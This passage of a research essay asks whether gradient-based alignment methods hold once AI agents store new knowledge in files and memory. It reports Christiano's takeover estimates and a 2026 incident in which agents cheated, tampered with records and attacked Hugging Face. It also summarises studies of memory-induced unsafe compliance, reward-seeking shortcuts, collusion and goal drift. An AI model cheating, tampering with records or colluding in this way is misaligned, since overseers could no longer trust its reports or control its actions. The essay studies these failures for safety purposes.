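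If AI systems took over all of this research, each improvement would make them better at finding the next, but the next would also be harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares these two effects for a fixed amount of hardware. Its main parameter, written here as ρ, is the number of times AI software doubles in capability when the total research effort so far doubles once. Each doubling of the software also doubles the research capacity of the AI systems, so the time between doublings changes each time by a factor of

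2^(1/ρ − 1)

If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next ones take:

| ρ | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 days | 120 days | 240 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2 | 21 days | 15 days | 11 days |

Above 1, progress keeps accelerating until it nears some physical limit. Below 1, it fizzles out, though it can still be fast for a year or so.

One estimate of ρ from image recognition is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought thinks that better prompts, scaffolds and entirely new abilities push the figure higher, and guesses that it lies between 1 and 4. But those estimates come from years when researchers had more computing power for experiments each year. If hardware is fixed, Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2, so progress could speed up or slow down. METR's result can't settle this, because people still do much of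 the research at Anthropic and its hardware is still growing. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and isn't confident.

Training time could be a bottleneck, which matters for Soares's forecast. If AI researchers make 10 useful discoveries a month and the developer trains a new model every 90 days, up to 30 discoveries are not yet in the weights at any time. If research becomes ten times as fast and training doesn't, that maximum rises to 300, and the developer would have to train a new model every nine days to bring it back to 30. Agents would then have good reason to use new knowledge straight from their files. Forethought similarly suggests that slow training would push researchers towards scaffolds, prompts and other improvements that need little or no retraining.

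Training could also speed up. In Forethought's example, a developer whose methods become 30 times as efficient can cut each run to a third of its length and still get ten times the benefit of an old run. Anthropic already trains new models in quick succession, and finished three unreleased ones between July and October 2026, according to the Indian Express. While discoveries wait for the next training run, agents could use some of them straight from their files, such as new lemmas and better prompts, but not better training methods.

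## What would the shift do to alignment methods that rely on gradients?

Until the next training run, an agent's discoveries stay in its files, and nobody has trained the model to use them safely. How much this matters depends on what each alignment method uses gradient steps for.

### What the main methods assume

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

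1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. Gradient descent then adjusts the main model to write answers that score higher. In some versions, an AI system compares the answers instead of people. Either way, the method depends on bad behaviour showing up in something a grader sees, and on the weights that produced it also producing the system's later behaviour.

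Other methods start from written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, then trains on the rewrites. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before it answers. These methods rely on the model recognising when a principle applies, even in situations the principle's writers did not foresee.

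When an AI's work is too hard for people to judge unaided, other AI systems can help. In one proposal, called debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which made the better case. Training can use these verdicts as rewards. The approach assumes that the helpers understand the work about as well as the system that produced it, and that it is easier to expose a bad argument than to win with one.

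The Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed the research problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in December 2021. Suppose an AI predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. A thief takes the diamond from the vault and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The camera's image looks normal, but the network's internal activity may encode that the diamond is gone. ARC wants to train a second output, called a reporter, that uses this activity to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

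People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that reveals what the network knows gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Both have the same loss, so training may produce the second. A solution would have to make gradient descent find the honest reporter and keep it up to date as the network changes.

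### Soares's two objections

In an imagined conversation with the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Soares discusses an ELK plan in which developers train a reporter alongside the main AI. A third system uses the reporter's answers to bring out bad behaviour so that gradient descent can remove it. The plan assumes that if gradient descent can build an intelligence, it can also build something that decodes it.

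Soares then supposes that the AI takes a sharp left turn, and that flaws in its aims that had made no difference before suddenly matter. His first objection is that its recent gains may not have come from gradient descent. In that case, Soares writes, "You might not be able to just 'expose the bad behavior' to gradients" that would correct it, "at least not easily and quickly". This leaves open the possibility that correction would be difficult or slow but still achievable.

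His second objection is that the AI's concepts might quickly become unreadable to the reporter. He compares this to researchers scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The researchers learn to decode the visual cortex, and their tools work well up through the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract ideas, and a tool for decoding what an animal sees is little use for following its reasoning about topology.

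The reporter might keep up, but Soares thinks developers would then face the same problem with the reporter. Decoding such an alien mind would take a lot of ability, perhaps of a kind that only systems past the sharp left turn have. Developers would then have to keep the reporter honest through its own sharp left turn. Soares says nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system directed at any one aim, and honesty is harder to specify than most.

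### Does the gradient disappear?

Developers can still use gradients to train an agent that keeps its new knowledge in files. They can put the files in the model's input, let the agent work, grade the result and adjust the weights. But the adjustment fits the files they used and may not work as well with others.

A very simple example shows why. Let a behaviour equal w × e, where w is a weight and e stands for what the agent has stored, and suppose the developer wants the behaviour to equal 1. Training took place with e = 1 and settled on w = 1. Later the store grows to e = 3, so the behaviour is 3 and the loss is (3 − 1)² = 4. The slope of the loss with respect to w is

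2 × e × (w × e − 1) = 2 × 3 × 2 = 12

so there is plenty of gradient to follow. It leads to w = 1/3, which is right for this agent. But another agent with the same weights and the original store now behaves at 1/3 instead of 1.

A real network can learn to respond differently to different notes, so the conflict would rarely be this stark. But developers would still need examples from many stores of notes, and they can't train on notes that no agent has written yet. For knowledge kept in files, Soares's first objection is therefore mostly about delay and coverage. Developers can compute a gradient, but only after someone notices the bad behaviour, which may be months after the agent began to use the knowledge.

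### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, answered Soares in a 2022 comment. He complained that Soares had pointed to new sources of ability without explaining why existing alignment work couldn't deal with them. ARC's researchers, he wrote, describe particular ways in which an AI's abilities might extend far beyond its training, such as longer chains of valid deduction or continued trial and error after release, and ask whether a proposed alignment method would extend equally far. He named four sources of ability that could challenge ARC's plans, but thought none would be fatal to them.

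The first is internal search, where a trained network might itself look for hypotheses that fit the data or for plans that work. Developers couldn't apply their methods to that search directly, because it happens inside the network. They would need gradient descent to produce a network that aligns its own search, which means rewarding the network for doing so and making an aligned search about as easy for gradient descent to find as a misaligned one. Christiano saw no reason why either should be impossible. The inner search might not use gradient descent, but ARC tries to avoid methods that depend on such details.

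Another source is selection among patterns of thought. Some patterns might dominate an AI's behaviour because they are good at gaining influence, even though the AI never judged that they would work well, much as a catchy idea spreads among people who would be better off without it. Christiano found this case trickier, since the AI has less control over the process. One possible answer is for the AI to run deliberate searches that are more powerful than the accidental one. He thought this would be hard but gave it low priority because it seemed remote from the systems of the time.

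An AI might also reason about how to think better, or adopt new algorithms that bring their own risks. Christiano hopes that an AI that is aligned so far will try to think in aligned ways. He uses Soares's own comparison with human evolution to argue that culture diverged from evolution's "aim" because humans never had that aim. If humans had cared about how much human DNA exists, they would have used their culture to increase it, at least to the extent that people steer culture deliberately.

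An AI might want to stay aligned and still fail, just as people who want humanity to flourish may build a machine that ruins it. Christiano accepts that the problem is real, but he would treat it like the problems of future generations, since an aligned AI would see the danger and work on it. Faster progress would bring both new algorithms and solutions sooner, and he knew of no argument that later algorithms would be harder to align than present ones.

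He thought the objection about unreadable concepts either restated that ELK is difficult or repeated the point about gradients. In ARC's plan, developers would update the reporter along with the network, rather than have a separate AI try to decode an alien mind. At each gradient step, they would start with a good reporter and need to find a slightly different one. He asked Soares to describe a specific computation for which this would fail.

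Christiano concluded that the problems most likely to occur come from gradient descent itself. He would work on those first, because the other problems look similar to them or include them. One commenter objected that stating the problem concretely may be the hardest part, in which case working only on concrete examples would miss it. Christiano answered that he wanted examples, not formal definitions. He also said that existing alignment plans already failed for more basic reasons, so nobody had a plan that failed only because of a sharp left turn.

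His reply is a good answer to the idea that a new source of ability automatically defeats alignment. When an agent keeps files, the trained model still controls what goes into them and how they are used. But the reply depends on two doubtful assumptions, that the model is aligned to begin with and that deliberate reasoning, more than selection, determines what the agent keeps. Selection now looks more likely to matter than it did in 2022. If thousands of agents share one store, the entries they copy most often will spread, even if those entries serve no one's purposes.

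### Christiano's warning in 2026

By November 2026 Christiano no longer thought developers could count on starting with an aligned model. In the first of three lectures in Toronto, reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026), he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at roughly even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but hoped it would be much lower because they won't do that.

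He has no quantitative model behind these figures and calls any such number a subjective opinion. *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (Infobae, 2026) reports that in September he put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an interview after the lectures in which he said the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, partly because AI had progressed much faster in mathematics and computer science than he had expected.

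Christiano thinks the danger comes from what training rewards. According to Wiblin's summary of the lectures, current methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) had already argued that models trained like those of the time could learn to deceive people for higher reward, and could acquire goals that they would keep pursuing in situations unlike their training.

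Christiano's main example is an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks in an environment that should have been isolated. Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared channel, and that some 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Christiano says the agents cheated to get good marks and tampered with records to do it, according to Infobae. Wiblin summarises Christiano's view as being that the incident went almost the way an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim to take full control.

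The incident is relevant to both sides of the argument with Soares. The agents coordinated through text outside their weights, so no gradient step had produced the particular plan they followed. But Christiano traces the motive to training, as he would have predicted in 2022. His warning also weakens his earlier reassurance. A model that is aligned so far may try to keep its new knowledge and methods aligned, but a model that seeks high scores would presumably use them for that purpose.

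He also has less confidence in the methods themselves. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports his view that reinforcement learning from human feedback is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point". He thinks ARC's research has a chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

### Do capabilities or alignment generalise further?

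Alignment researchers disagree about whether a small flaw that training leaves in a system's aims would fade or grow as the system learns more. Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes quotes at length, holds that "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far". His reason is that a failed prediction helps the learner fix the false belief that caused it, but nothing similar corrects a slightly wrong goal as long as the system scores well in training.

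Suppose that flawed training data teach a model that answers to problems with logarithms usually begin with the digit 2. When the model later calculates how a bridge behaves in a storm, its results will be inconsistent, and it can trace the error and stop using the rule. If other flawed data also teach it to be kind but to make people dependent on it, it may notice this tendency, but nothing it observes about bridges, storms or people will show that the tendency is an error, so whether it tries to change will depend on the goals it already has.

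Soares applies the same idea to humans. Hunger and sexual desire led our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but when people became clever enough to understand reproduction as a goal, they invented condoms rather than adopt that goal. *A central AI alignment problem* predicts that an AI's alignment will fail in a similar way once its abilities extend far beyond its training. Soares imagines systems that allow themselves to be switched off, avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly, until their abilities increase sharply. He said in advance that he would not count good answers to moral questions as evidence that alignment is easy.

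Beren Millidge argued the opposite in 2024. He noted that reward models are often small additions to a language model and take little effort to train, which suggests that judging outcomes is easier than producing them. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and children know what they want long before they can get it. A model also learns about human values in pretraining, because people write about them constantly. And a model that is unsure whether something is good can assume it's bad and do little harm, but assuming the worst won't help it complete a difficult task.

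Pope takes Millidge's side. Byrnes illustrates their argument with his own view of super-plagues. He doesn't know how to make one, but he is firmly against doing so. If developers can give an AI preferences like this, those preferences will apply to things that nobody yet knows how to do. New knowledge in a file would then be no special threat, because the model would already have preferences about what people could do with it.

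Millidge's evidence is mainly about whether a model can learn what people value, while Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what the model will pursue. The cheating that Christiano describes is some evidence that a model can know what people value without pursuing it, since a model that hides its cheating better after a penalty probably knows that people object to it. Millidge accepts part of this concern. He warned that a capable model trained directly against a weaker reward model might find and exploit the reward model's mistakes, and said he didn't fully understand how training instils values.

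The human case is inconclusive. Some writers argue that evolution's "alignment" of humans has held up fairly well, because most people still want children and the species hasn't died out. Byrnes thinks the answer depends on what we imagine the designer wanted. He concludes from the comparison that human behaviour would have surprised any designer, and that it became more surprising as people gained more options.

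### Byrnes's attempt to reconcile the two sides

Byrnes thinks much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how autonomous the AI is. If people take part in nearly every step, they can say what they think of each new option, and the optimists' argument works. But if an AI has ideas, selects among them and builds on the results by itself for a long time, its good behaviour has to survive many changes in what it knows and can do. He considers three reasons for optimism about the autonomous case.

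One possibility is that people will stay involved, as they did with the models of January 2025, when Byrnes was writing. He doesn't expect this to last, and the pace of recent work supports him. OpenAI's agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem exchanged more than eight messages a second, too many for anyone to approve each step. Byrnes adds that AI tools with little autonomy might make alignment researchers 50% more productive, but that a tenfold gain would require systems that already run the whole cycle alone. Developers therefore can't rely on getting that much help before the danger arrives.

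Another hope is that an AI's motives will stay the same because it applies its inventiveness only to the task it was given. An AI designing proteins would find new ways to design proteins, but it wouldn't rethink what it wants. Soares has argued that this kind of research requires an AI to think about its own thinking, which leads it to re-examine itself, with unpredictable results. Byrnes isn't sure he agrees. He says the outcome depends on how developers build the AI, and he considers this hope neither safe by default nor doomed.

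The remaining hope is that developers will do better than evolution did, since they can test a system before release, inspect its internals and supervise it afterwards. One commenter on Byrnes's essay added that evolution gave humans only crude drives, whereas a language model learns from millions of accounts of how people feel, along with court judgments and works of philosophy. Byrnes, who leans towards pessimism, replied that good behaviour in today's models doesn't show whether this hope is justified, because by his account they hadn't yet gone through the change that worries him.

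His distinction is useful because it separates autonomy from where knowledge is stored. An agent could build a large library of notes while people review every entry, and a model with no notes could act for days without supervision. Moving new ability out of the weights makes alignment harder mainly when the agent also gains knowledge faster than people can review it.

### Which assumptions would fail, and which would survive?

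If most new ability comes to be stored outside the weights, developers who train on human or AI feedback could no longer assume that graders have seen behaviour similar to how agents will later behave. A reward model trained before an agent made its discoveries has never scored an action that depends on them. But the agent would still use the weights shaped by feedback to read every note and choose every action. A model trained to refuse to help with biological weapons can also refuse when the technique comes from a file, provided that it recognises what the technique is for. The tendency to seek high scores arises in training, so it would be a problem even if no agent kept notes.

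Written principles should survive the shift better, because a principle can be about results and so can cover methods nobody had thought of when it was written. The model would still interpret the principle with the same weights, but it might fail to recognise when the principle applies, especially if the harm comes from many steps that each look innocent. With or without the shift, it is an open question whether the model follows the principles or has only learned to give answers that graders like.

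AI-assisted judging has an advantage here because the helper can read the same files as the agent. In the bug-finding experiment by Sehgal and colleagues, a model did far better with another model's notes than without them. A judge without access to an agent's notes could be at a similar disadvantage, even with the same weights.

This method also has weaknesses that don't depend on where knowledge is stored. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that helping people avoid being fooled works only if it is easier than fooling them in nearly all cases, because a hostile system would look for the exceptions. Christiano expects that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow, so they will have to rely on AI to check AI. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) notes that this is riskier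 because AI systems can obscure what they are doing.

The effect on ELK depends on how the shift happens. Christiano's plan updates the reporter at every gradient step, so it doesn't help if ability grows between steps. But if the weights are frozen, the network that the reporter reads stays the same. The reporter then has to interpret unfamiliar content in a familiar network, which is probably easier than following a changing network. People can also read the files directly, though that helps less with something as long as the Riemann proof.

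If Byrnes is right that a model can't master a deep new field without changing its weights, the most worrying new concepts would come only with weight updates. Developers could then update the reporter too, as Christiano proposed, but only if they control those updates. A system that trains itself as it works would still use gradients, so all four methods could still be applied, but its own learning rule would determine what it is trained to do unless developers built their alignment training into that rule. Even with full control of training, developers would still need a way to tell an honest reporter from one that predicts what people will believe.

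## Do trained values hold as an agent accumulates knowledge?

An agent that behaves well at first may behave badly after it accumulates knowledge, even though its weights haven't changed. Since 2025 researchers have tested for this by building up memory, tools or examples around a model and measuring its conduct before and after. In most of these experiments conduct got worse, sometimes sharply. But the models mostly seem to have been following the accumulated material, and there is little sign that any of them acquired new aims.

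### Contraception and human aims

Soares cites contraception as a case where people's abilities grew but their aims did not follow, because they adopted it without any great change in their genes. He adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but aren't tempted to rewire their brains to eat only as much as reproduction requires, so greater understanding has improved their beliefs without changing what they want.

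Pope replies that this is the wrong comparison, because ancient and modern people are separate learners trained in different surroundings. Each person's brain learns from birth, through rewards and failed predictions, and nobody learned to live on the savannah and was then moved to a city. Comparing their behaviour therefore shows what happens when someone trains a fresh copy of a system on new data, not what happens when an already trained system meets a new situation.

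Pope's point is a good one about people, but an agent with fixed weights finishes training in one setting and then works in another with a growing store of notes. The human case is therefore weak evidence about such agents in either direction, and direct experiments on them should count for more.

Human drives have persisted through cultural change. People kept enjoying food as they changed how they produced and cooked it, and contraception is useful because they still want sex. But culture broke the link between satisfying these drives and having more descendants. Similar persistence in an agent's trained values would be less reassuring to a developer who also wants to preserve the values' effects. An agent trained to be reluctant to cause harm might keep that reluctance however much it learns, yet still cause harm through new methods that don't trigger it.

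### Harmless experience and harmful behaviour

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ran the most carefully controlled test of memory. They gave seven models memories that came only from harmless tasks, such as using websites or doing simulated housework, and then asked them to do harmful tasks. On all three sets of tests, every model carried out more of the harmful requests with these memories than without them.

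A longer input can change a model's behaviour regardless of its content. To check for this, the researchers removed the memories and padded the ordinary instructions until the input was as long as before. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks that five of the models carried out when they used ReasoningBank to store memories.

| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Padding of equal length |
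|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Padding made little difference, so the content of the memories must have caused most of the rise. Claude's five-point rise could be chance on its own, but memories also raised its rate in the household tests, from 30.1% to 36.8%, while padding lowered it to 26.8%.

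Zhao and colleagues then read cases where a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Usually the agent had applied a general routine, such as opening a container and placing something in it, or a step that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. But in 18 to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly taught the agent the right output format, so it could finish a harmful task it had previously failed. That part of the rise in unsafe responses reflects greater ability, and the agent may have been just as willing to do the task before.

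The rate of harmful behaviour also rose with the number of memories the software retrieved for each task. Most of the increase came early, and no model returned to its starting level, even in runs of about 800 steps.

### Shortcuts that earned rewards

In those experiments the memories encouraged agents to act but didn't favour any particular kind of misconduct. Memory can do more damage when it records that a bad shortcut worked.

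Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Your Agent May Misevolve* as part of a wider problem they call misevolution, in which an agent's attempts to improve itself have harmful side effects. They wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In one medical case the history favoured reassurance, and when a patient reported having been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered comfort and suggested deep breathing. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the action that had succeeded before, against the interests of users or others, in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, none of the seven models did so in any case.

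The researchers had designed these histories to mislead, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often agents would mislead themselves. In a smaller test, a customer service agent built its own history over 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50, and a developer who checked it then would have seen nothing wrong. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds please customers. By the 60th conversation, its safety had collapsed.

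One coding agent became less likely to refuse harmful requests even without misleading rewards. Shao and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, fix ordinary software bugs and distil strategies from the work. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its input. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter of cases.

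*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) argues that experience can push an agent past a point where immediate rewards outweigh its training. In the paper's test, a model could solve maths problems directly, with a penalty of 0.2 units, or use a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A right answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The researchers trained two versions of a small Qwen model to use the tool, then let all the models build up a history of easy problems before testing them on hard ones.

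| Model | Tool use at start | Tool use at end | Hard problems solved at start | Hard problems solved at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen, no extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen, trained on preferred answers | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen, trained by reinforcement learning | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The version trained by reinforcement learning used tools more than the ordinary Qwen model at the start and less at the end. A trained habit can evidently fade quickly when recent experience discourages it.

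Han and colleagues call the new behaviour self-interested, but their own numbers suggest something simpler. Skipping the tool saves 0.5 units, which is worthwhile on a hard problem only if it lowers the chance of a right answer by less than

0.5 / 5 = 10 percentage points

On an easy problem the limit is about 42 points, so skipping the tool there makes sense. On the hard problems, the model trained by reinforcement learning earned about 2.47 units per problem at the start and 1.97 at the end. The other three models also earned less. An agent that acted only to maximize its reward would have kept using the tool on hard problems. These agents seem to have carried over the habit of skipping it from the easy ones.

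### Conclusions about an agent's own aims

An agent's values could also change if it thinks about what it wants and reaches a new answer, as Soares expects advanced AI systems to do. Current models do this less than one might fear, although they have only faced mild tests.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, drafted one, tested it in conversations, and then either saved it or signaled that it had finished. In some runs, the model was told to become better by its own standards; in others, it was told to become happier or given no goal.

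Both Claude models stopped rewriting on their own in every run, with Claude Opus 4.5 usually needing only one to three rewrites. GPT-4o stopped on its own in 11% of runs, and Stroganov extended one of its other runs to 101 versions. Although the wording changed a good deal, honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models throughout the 54 runs, including the longest.

This is evidence that what the models wrote stayed stable, but their behavior could still have changed. Shao's coding agent, for example, might have described itself as careful both before and after its refusals fell by nearly half. The models in Stroganov's loop also learned little about the world between rewrites, so the experiment tests the effect of reflection more than that of growing knowledge.

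Written values can affect what an agent does. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave Claude Opus 5 one of several short statements of values and had it improve a program over 15 sessions. Across six tasks, an agent given a statement favouring openness to change scored higher than one given no statement in about 69% of pairings. An agent given a statement favouring caution and tradition did so in about 36%. Irrelevant text of similar length had no clear effect. Agents given different values also wrote different kinds of program.

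The software restored the original statement of values before every session. When Liang and colleagues instead let the agent revise its values, the differences in performance narrowed, with the best values doing worse and the worst doing better. This may be because the model's trained preferences pulled each statement towards the same middle. If so, the weights limited how far the values could drift, but they would also weaken the effect of wording a developer had chosen carefully. These values concerned ways of working, and values about harm might behave differently.

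Arguing with another model can change a model's positions much faster than reflecting alone. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated answer in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. In tests of what the models would do, both changed their behavior in about 40% of cases.

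The safety questions were ones the two models initially disagreed on, so many were probably close calls. Models changed less when nobody was trying to persuade them. After researching political thinkers on its own, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated political positions, and no model changed more than 11%. Reading long texts had a larger effect, up to 27.2% for Grok 4. Hiding the sentences most relevant to a question didn't reliably reduce the shift, so the general slant of a text may matter more than any particular fact in it. Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately and left open how long they last.

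### Habits and ideas that spread between agents

Agents that share a history can also pick up one another's behaviour. Han and colleagues had eight copies of a model play a game in which each chose whether to collude. They had trained some versions of the model not to. In one version of the game, colluders multiplied their capital by 1.2 if at least four agents colluded and by 0.8 if fewer did. Everyone else's capital stayed the same. After each round, every agent saw the others' choices and the results.

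Training reduced collusion at first, from 76.8% of choices to 35.7% with the more effective method. Whether the reduction lasted depended on how many agents had to collude to succeed. If two or four were enough, collusion usually succeeded and became more common over three rounds, as social learning overrode the training. In one game, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. If six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and social learning reinforced the training, so collusion often fell almost to zero.

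The agents had good reason to copy what worked. If s is the chance that collusion succeeds, it pays on average when

1.2s + 0.8(1 − s) > 1

that is, when s is above 50%. Seeing five colluders in the last round is strong evidence that it is. The experiment therefore shows a strategy spreading because it succeeded. Text could also spread simply because agents copy it, which is the possibility that Christiano found trickier.

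Notes might spread whether or not they are useful. Suppose 30 later sessions read each note, and each session has a probability c of copying it into a new note. One note then produces 30c copies on average. If c is 4%, that is 1.2 copies, so after 20 rounds there are about 38 times as many copies as at the start. If c is 3%, it is 0.9, and the note nearly disappears. A phrase that makes a note sound important could raise c from 3% to 4%, even if the note helps nobody. None of the experiments described here isolates this process, which would require tracking equally useful notes that differ in how much their wording encourages copying.

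### Agents that kept to their goals

Some newer models resist goal drift well unless they inherit it from another agent. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profits in a simulated stock market while news and messages urged them to cut emissions instead. GPT-4o mini drifted, but the seven newer models and variants showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

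The newer models then received GPT-4o mini's history and took over for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash took on its drift from the original goal and usually increased it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the original goal. In a harder test with a longer inherited history, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Results varied between runs and were quite different in a simulated emergency room, so a model that keeps its goal in one setting may not keep it in another.

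A trained model can also keep its alignment when interacting with other agents. In another of Han's tests, eight agents on two sides bargained over a number for six rounds. Agents built on the ordinary Qwen model and on GPT-4.1 mini increasingly gave way to the other side, while those trained to keep to their roles did so throughout. The erosion that Han and colleagues found elsewhere is therefore not inevitable, even under repeated pressure from other agents.

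### New aims or a misleading record?

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways an agent's memory can go wrong. Repeated summarising can distort facts, a poor way of working can become routine, and goals can shift. Only the third would confirm Soares's fear, and most of the measured changes have simpler explanations.

Some changes in an agent's behavior happen because it fails to see that a memory doesn't apply. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as impatience or a wish to save money, then gave agents tasks in which those preferences were irrelevant. The agents chose worse settings for their tools in 38 to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 12% when the memories were neutral. In *DRIFTLENS* (2026), stored details about the user also shifted the reasoning that models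 write out when they give advice. The shift was 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations and was distinguishable from the effect of irrelevant noise. An assistant that is too stingy because its user once asked for cheap flights misjudges what the user wants now.

Other failures come from reusing a tool on a task it doesn't suit. One of the agents that Shao and colleagues tested made a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The agent was trying to protect privacy in both cases, but the tool left in ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient.

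The best evidence for the simpler explanation, that the agent follows the examples in its memory, is that changing those examples changes its behaviour to match. When Zhao and colleagues stored examples of an agent refusing harmful requests, the agent carried out fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer harmless tasks. Memories of acting made it act more often. If the agent had acquired a harmful aim, a few examples of refusal shouldn't have had so broad an effect.

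Reminding agents to think also helps. When Shao and colleagues told agents that their memories were "for reference only" and that they must decide for themselves, the coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and harmful choices in the 40 reward cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. In one of Menon's tests, researchers replaced the agent's goal with its opposite after 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept following the old goal when it answered directly but switched when it reasoned first. *Technical Report* (2025), the original study of the stock-trading test, likewise linked drift to models' tendency to continue patterns more as their input gets longer.

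The harm is just as real whether an agent has bad aims or is following a bad example, because users deal with the whole system. A wounded patient needs an ambulance in either case. These tests also can't rule out changed aims, since an agent that had adopted a new goal and was hiding it might pass most of them. More convincing evidence of a new aim would be an agent that pursued it in unfamiliar ways or tried to protect the notes that supported it. The experiments weren't designed to look for that, and nearly all of them used models from 2024 and 2025 that worked alone for hours at most.

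### Does clearing the memory reverse the change?

A model with fixed weights keeps its trained values almost by definition as it accumulates knowledge. Emptying its memory and restoring its original instructions returns it to the exact state in which developers tested it.

Undoing only part of the change may achieve much less. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's self-description from careful to decisive and let it build up memories of users who liked quick, confident answers. Another model scored how strongly its responses showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 before the change and 7.0 with the new description and memories. When Tallam restored the careful description but kept the memories, it fell only to 5.4, so the share of the shift that remained was

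(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 68%

Anyone who read the agent's self-description would have thought the problem was fixed. The experiment used one model and five tasks. A follow-up used two models and 50 stored questions and answers on unrelated technical topics. Again, restoring the description left most of the change in place. But Tallam points out that any extra text might have altered the responses, so the follow-up can't show that the memories preserved the decisive style.

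Clearing an agent's entire memory also removes the useful knowledge it has gained. An agent that has worked for a year may have thousands of good notes and a few bad ones, and the bad ones can be hard to identify. The customer service agent's harmful lesson about refunds would have looked like a success when it was stored. Clearing the memory also doesn't remove the code the agent has written, the messages it has sent or the copies of its notes that other agents have made. If the agent reads any of these later, the behaviour may return.

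The reset works only while the lesson stays outside the weights. Shao and colleagues also found that models trained on coding problems they had set themselves became less safe, even when the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. After this training, one model gave safe responses to 59.5% of harmful requests. Further safety training raised that to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

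## How could a system that learns outside its weights be kept aligned?

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, its plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. The plan covers only abilities that models gain through gradient descent. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a model's goals might change because of what it learns while running, but leave that problem for later.

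### What Google DeepMind's plan assumes

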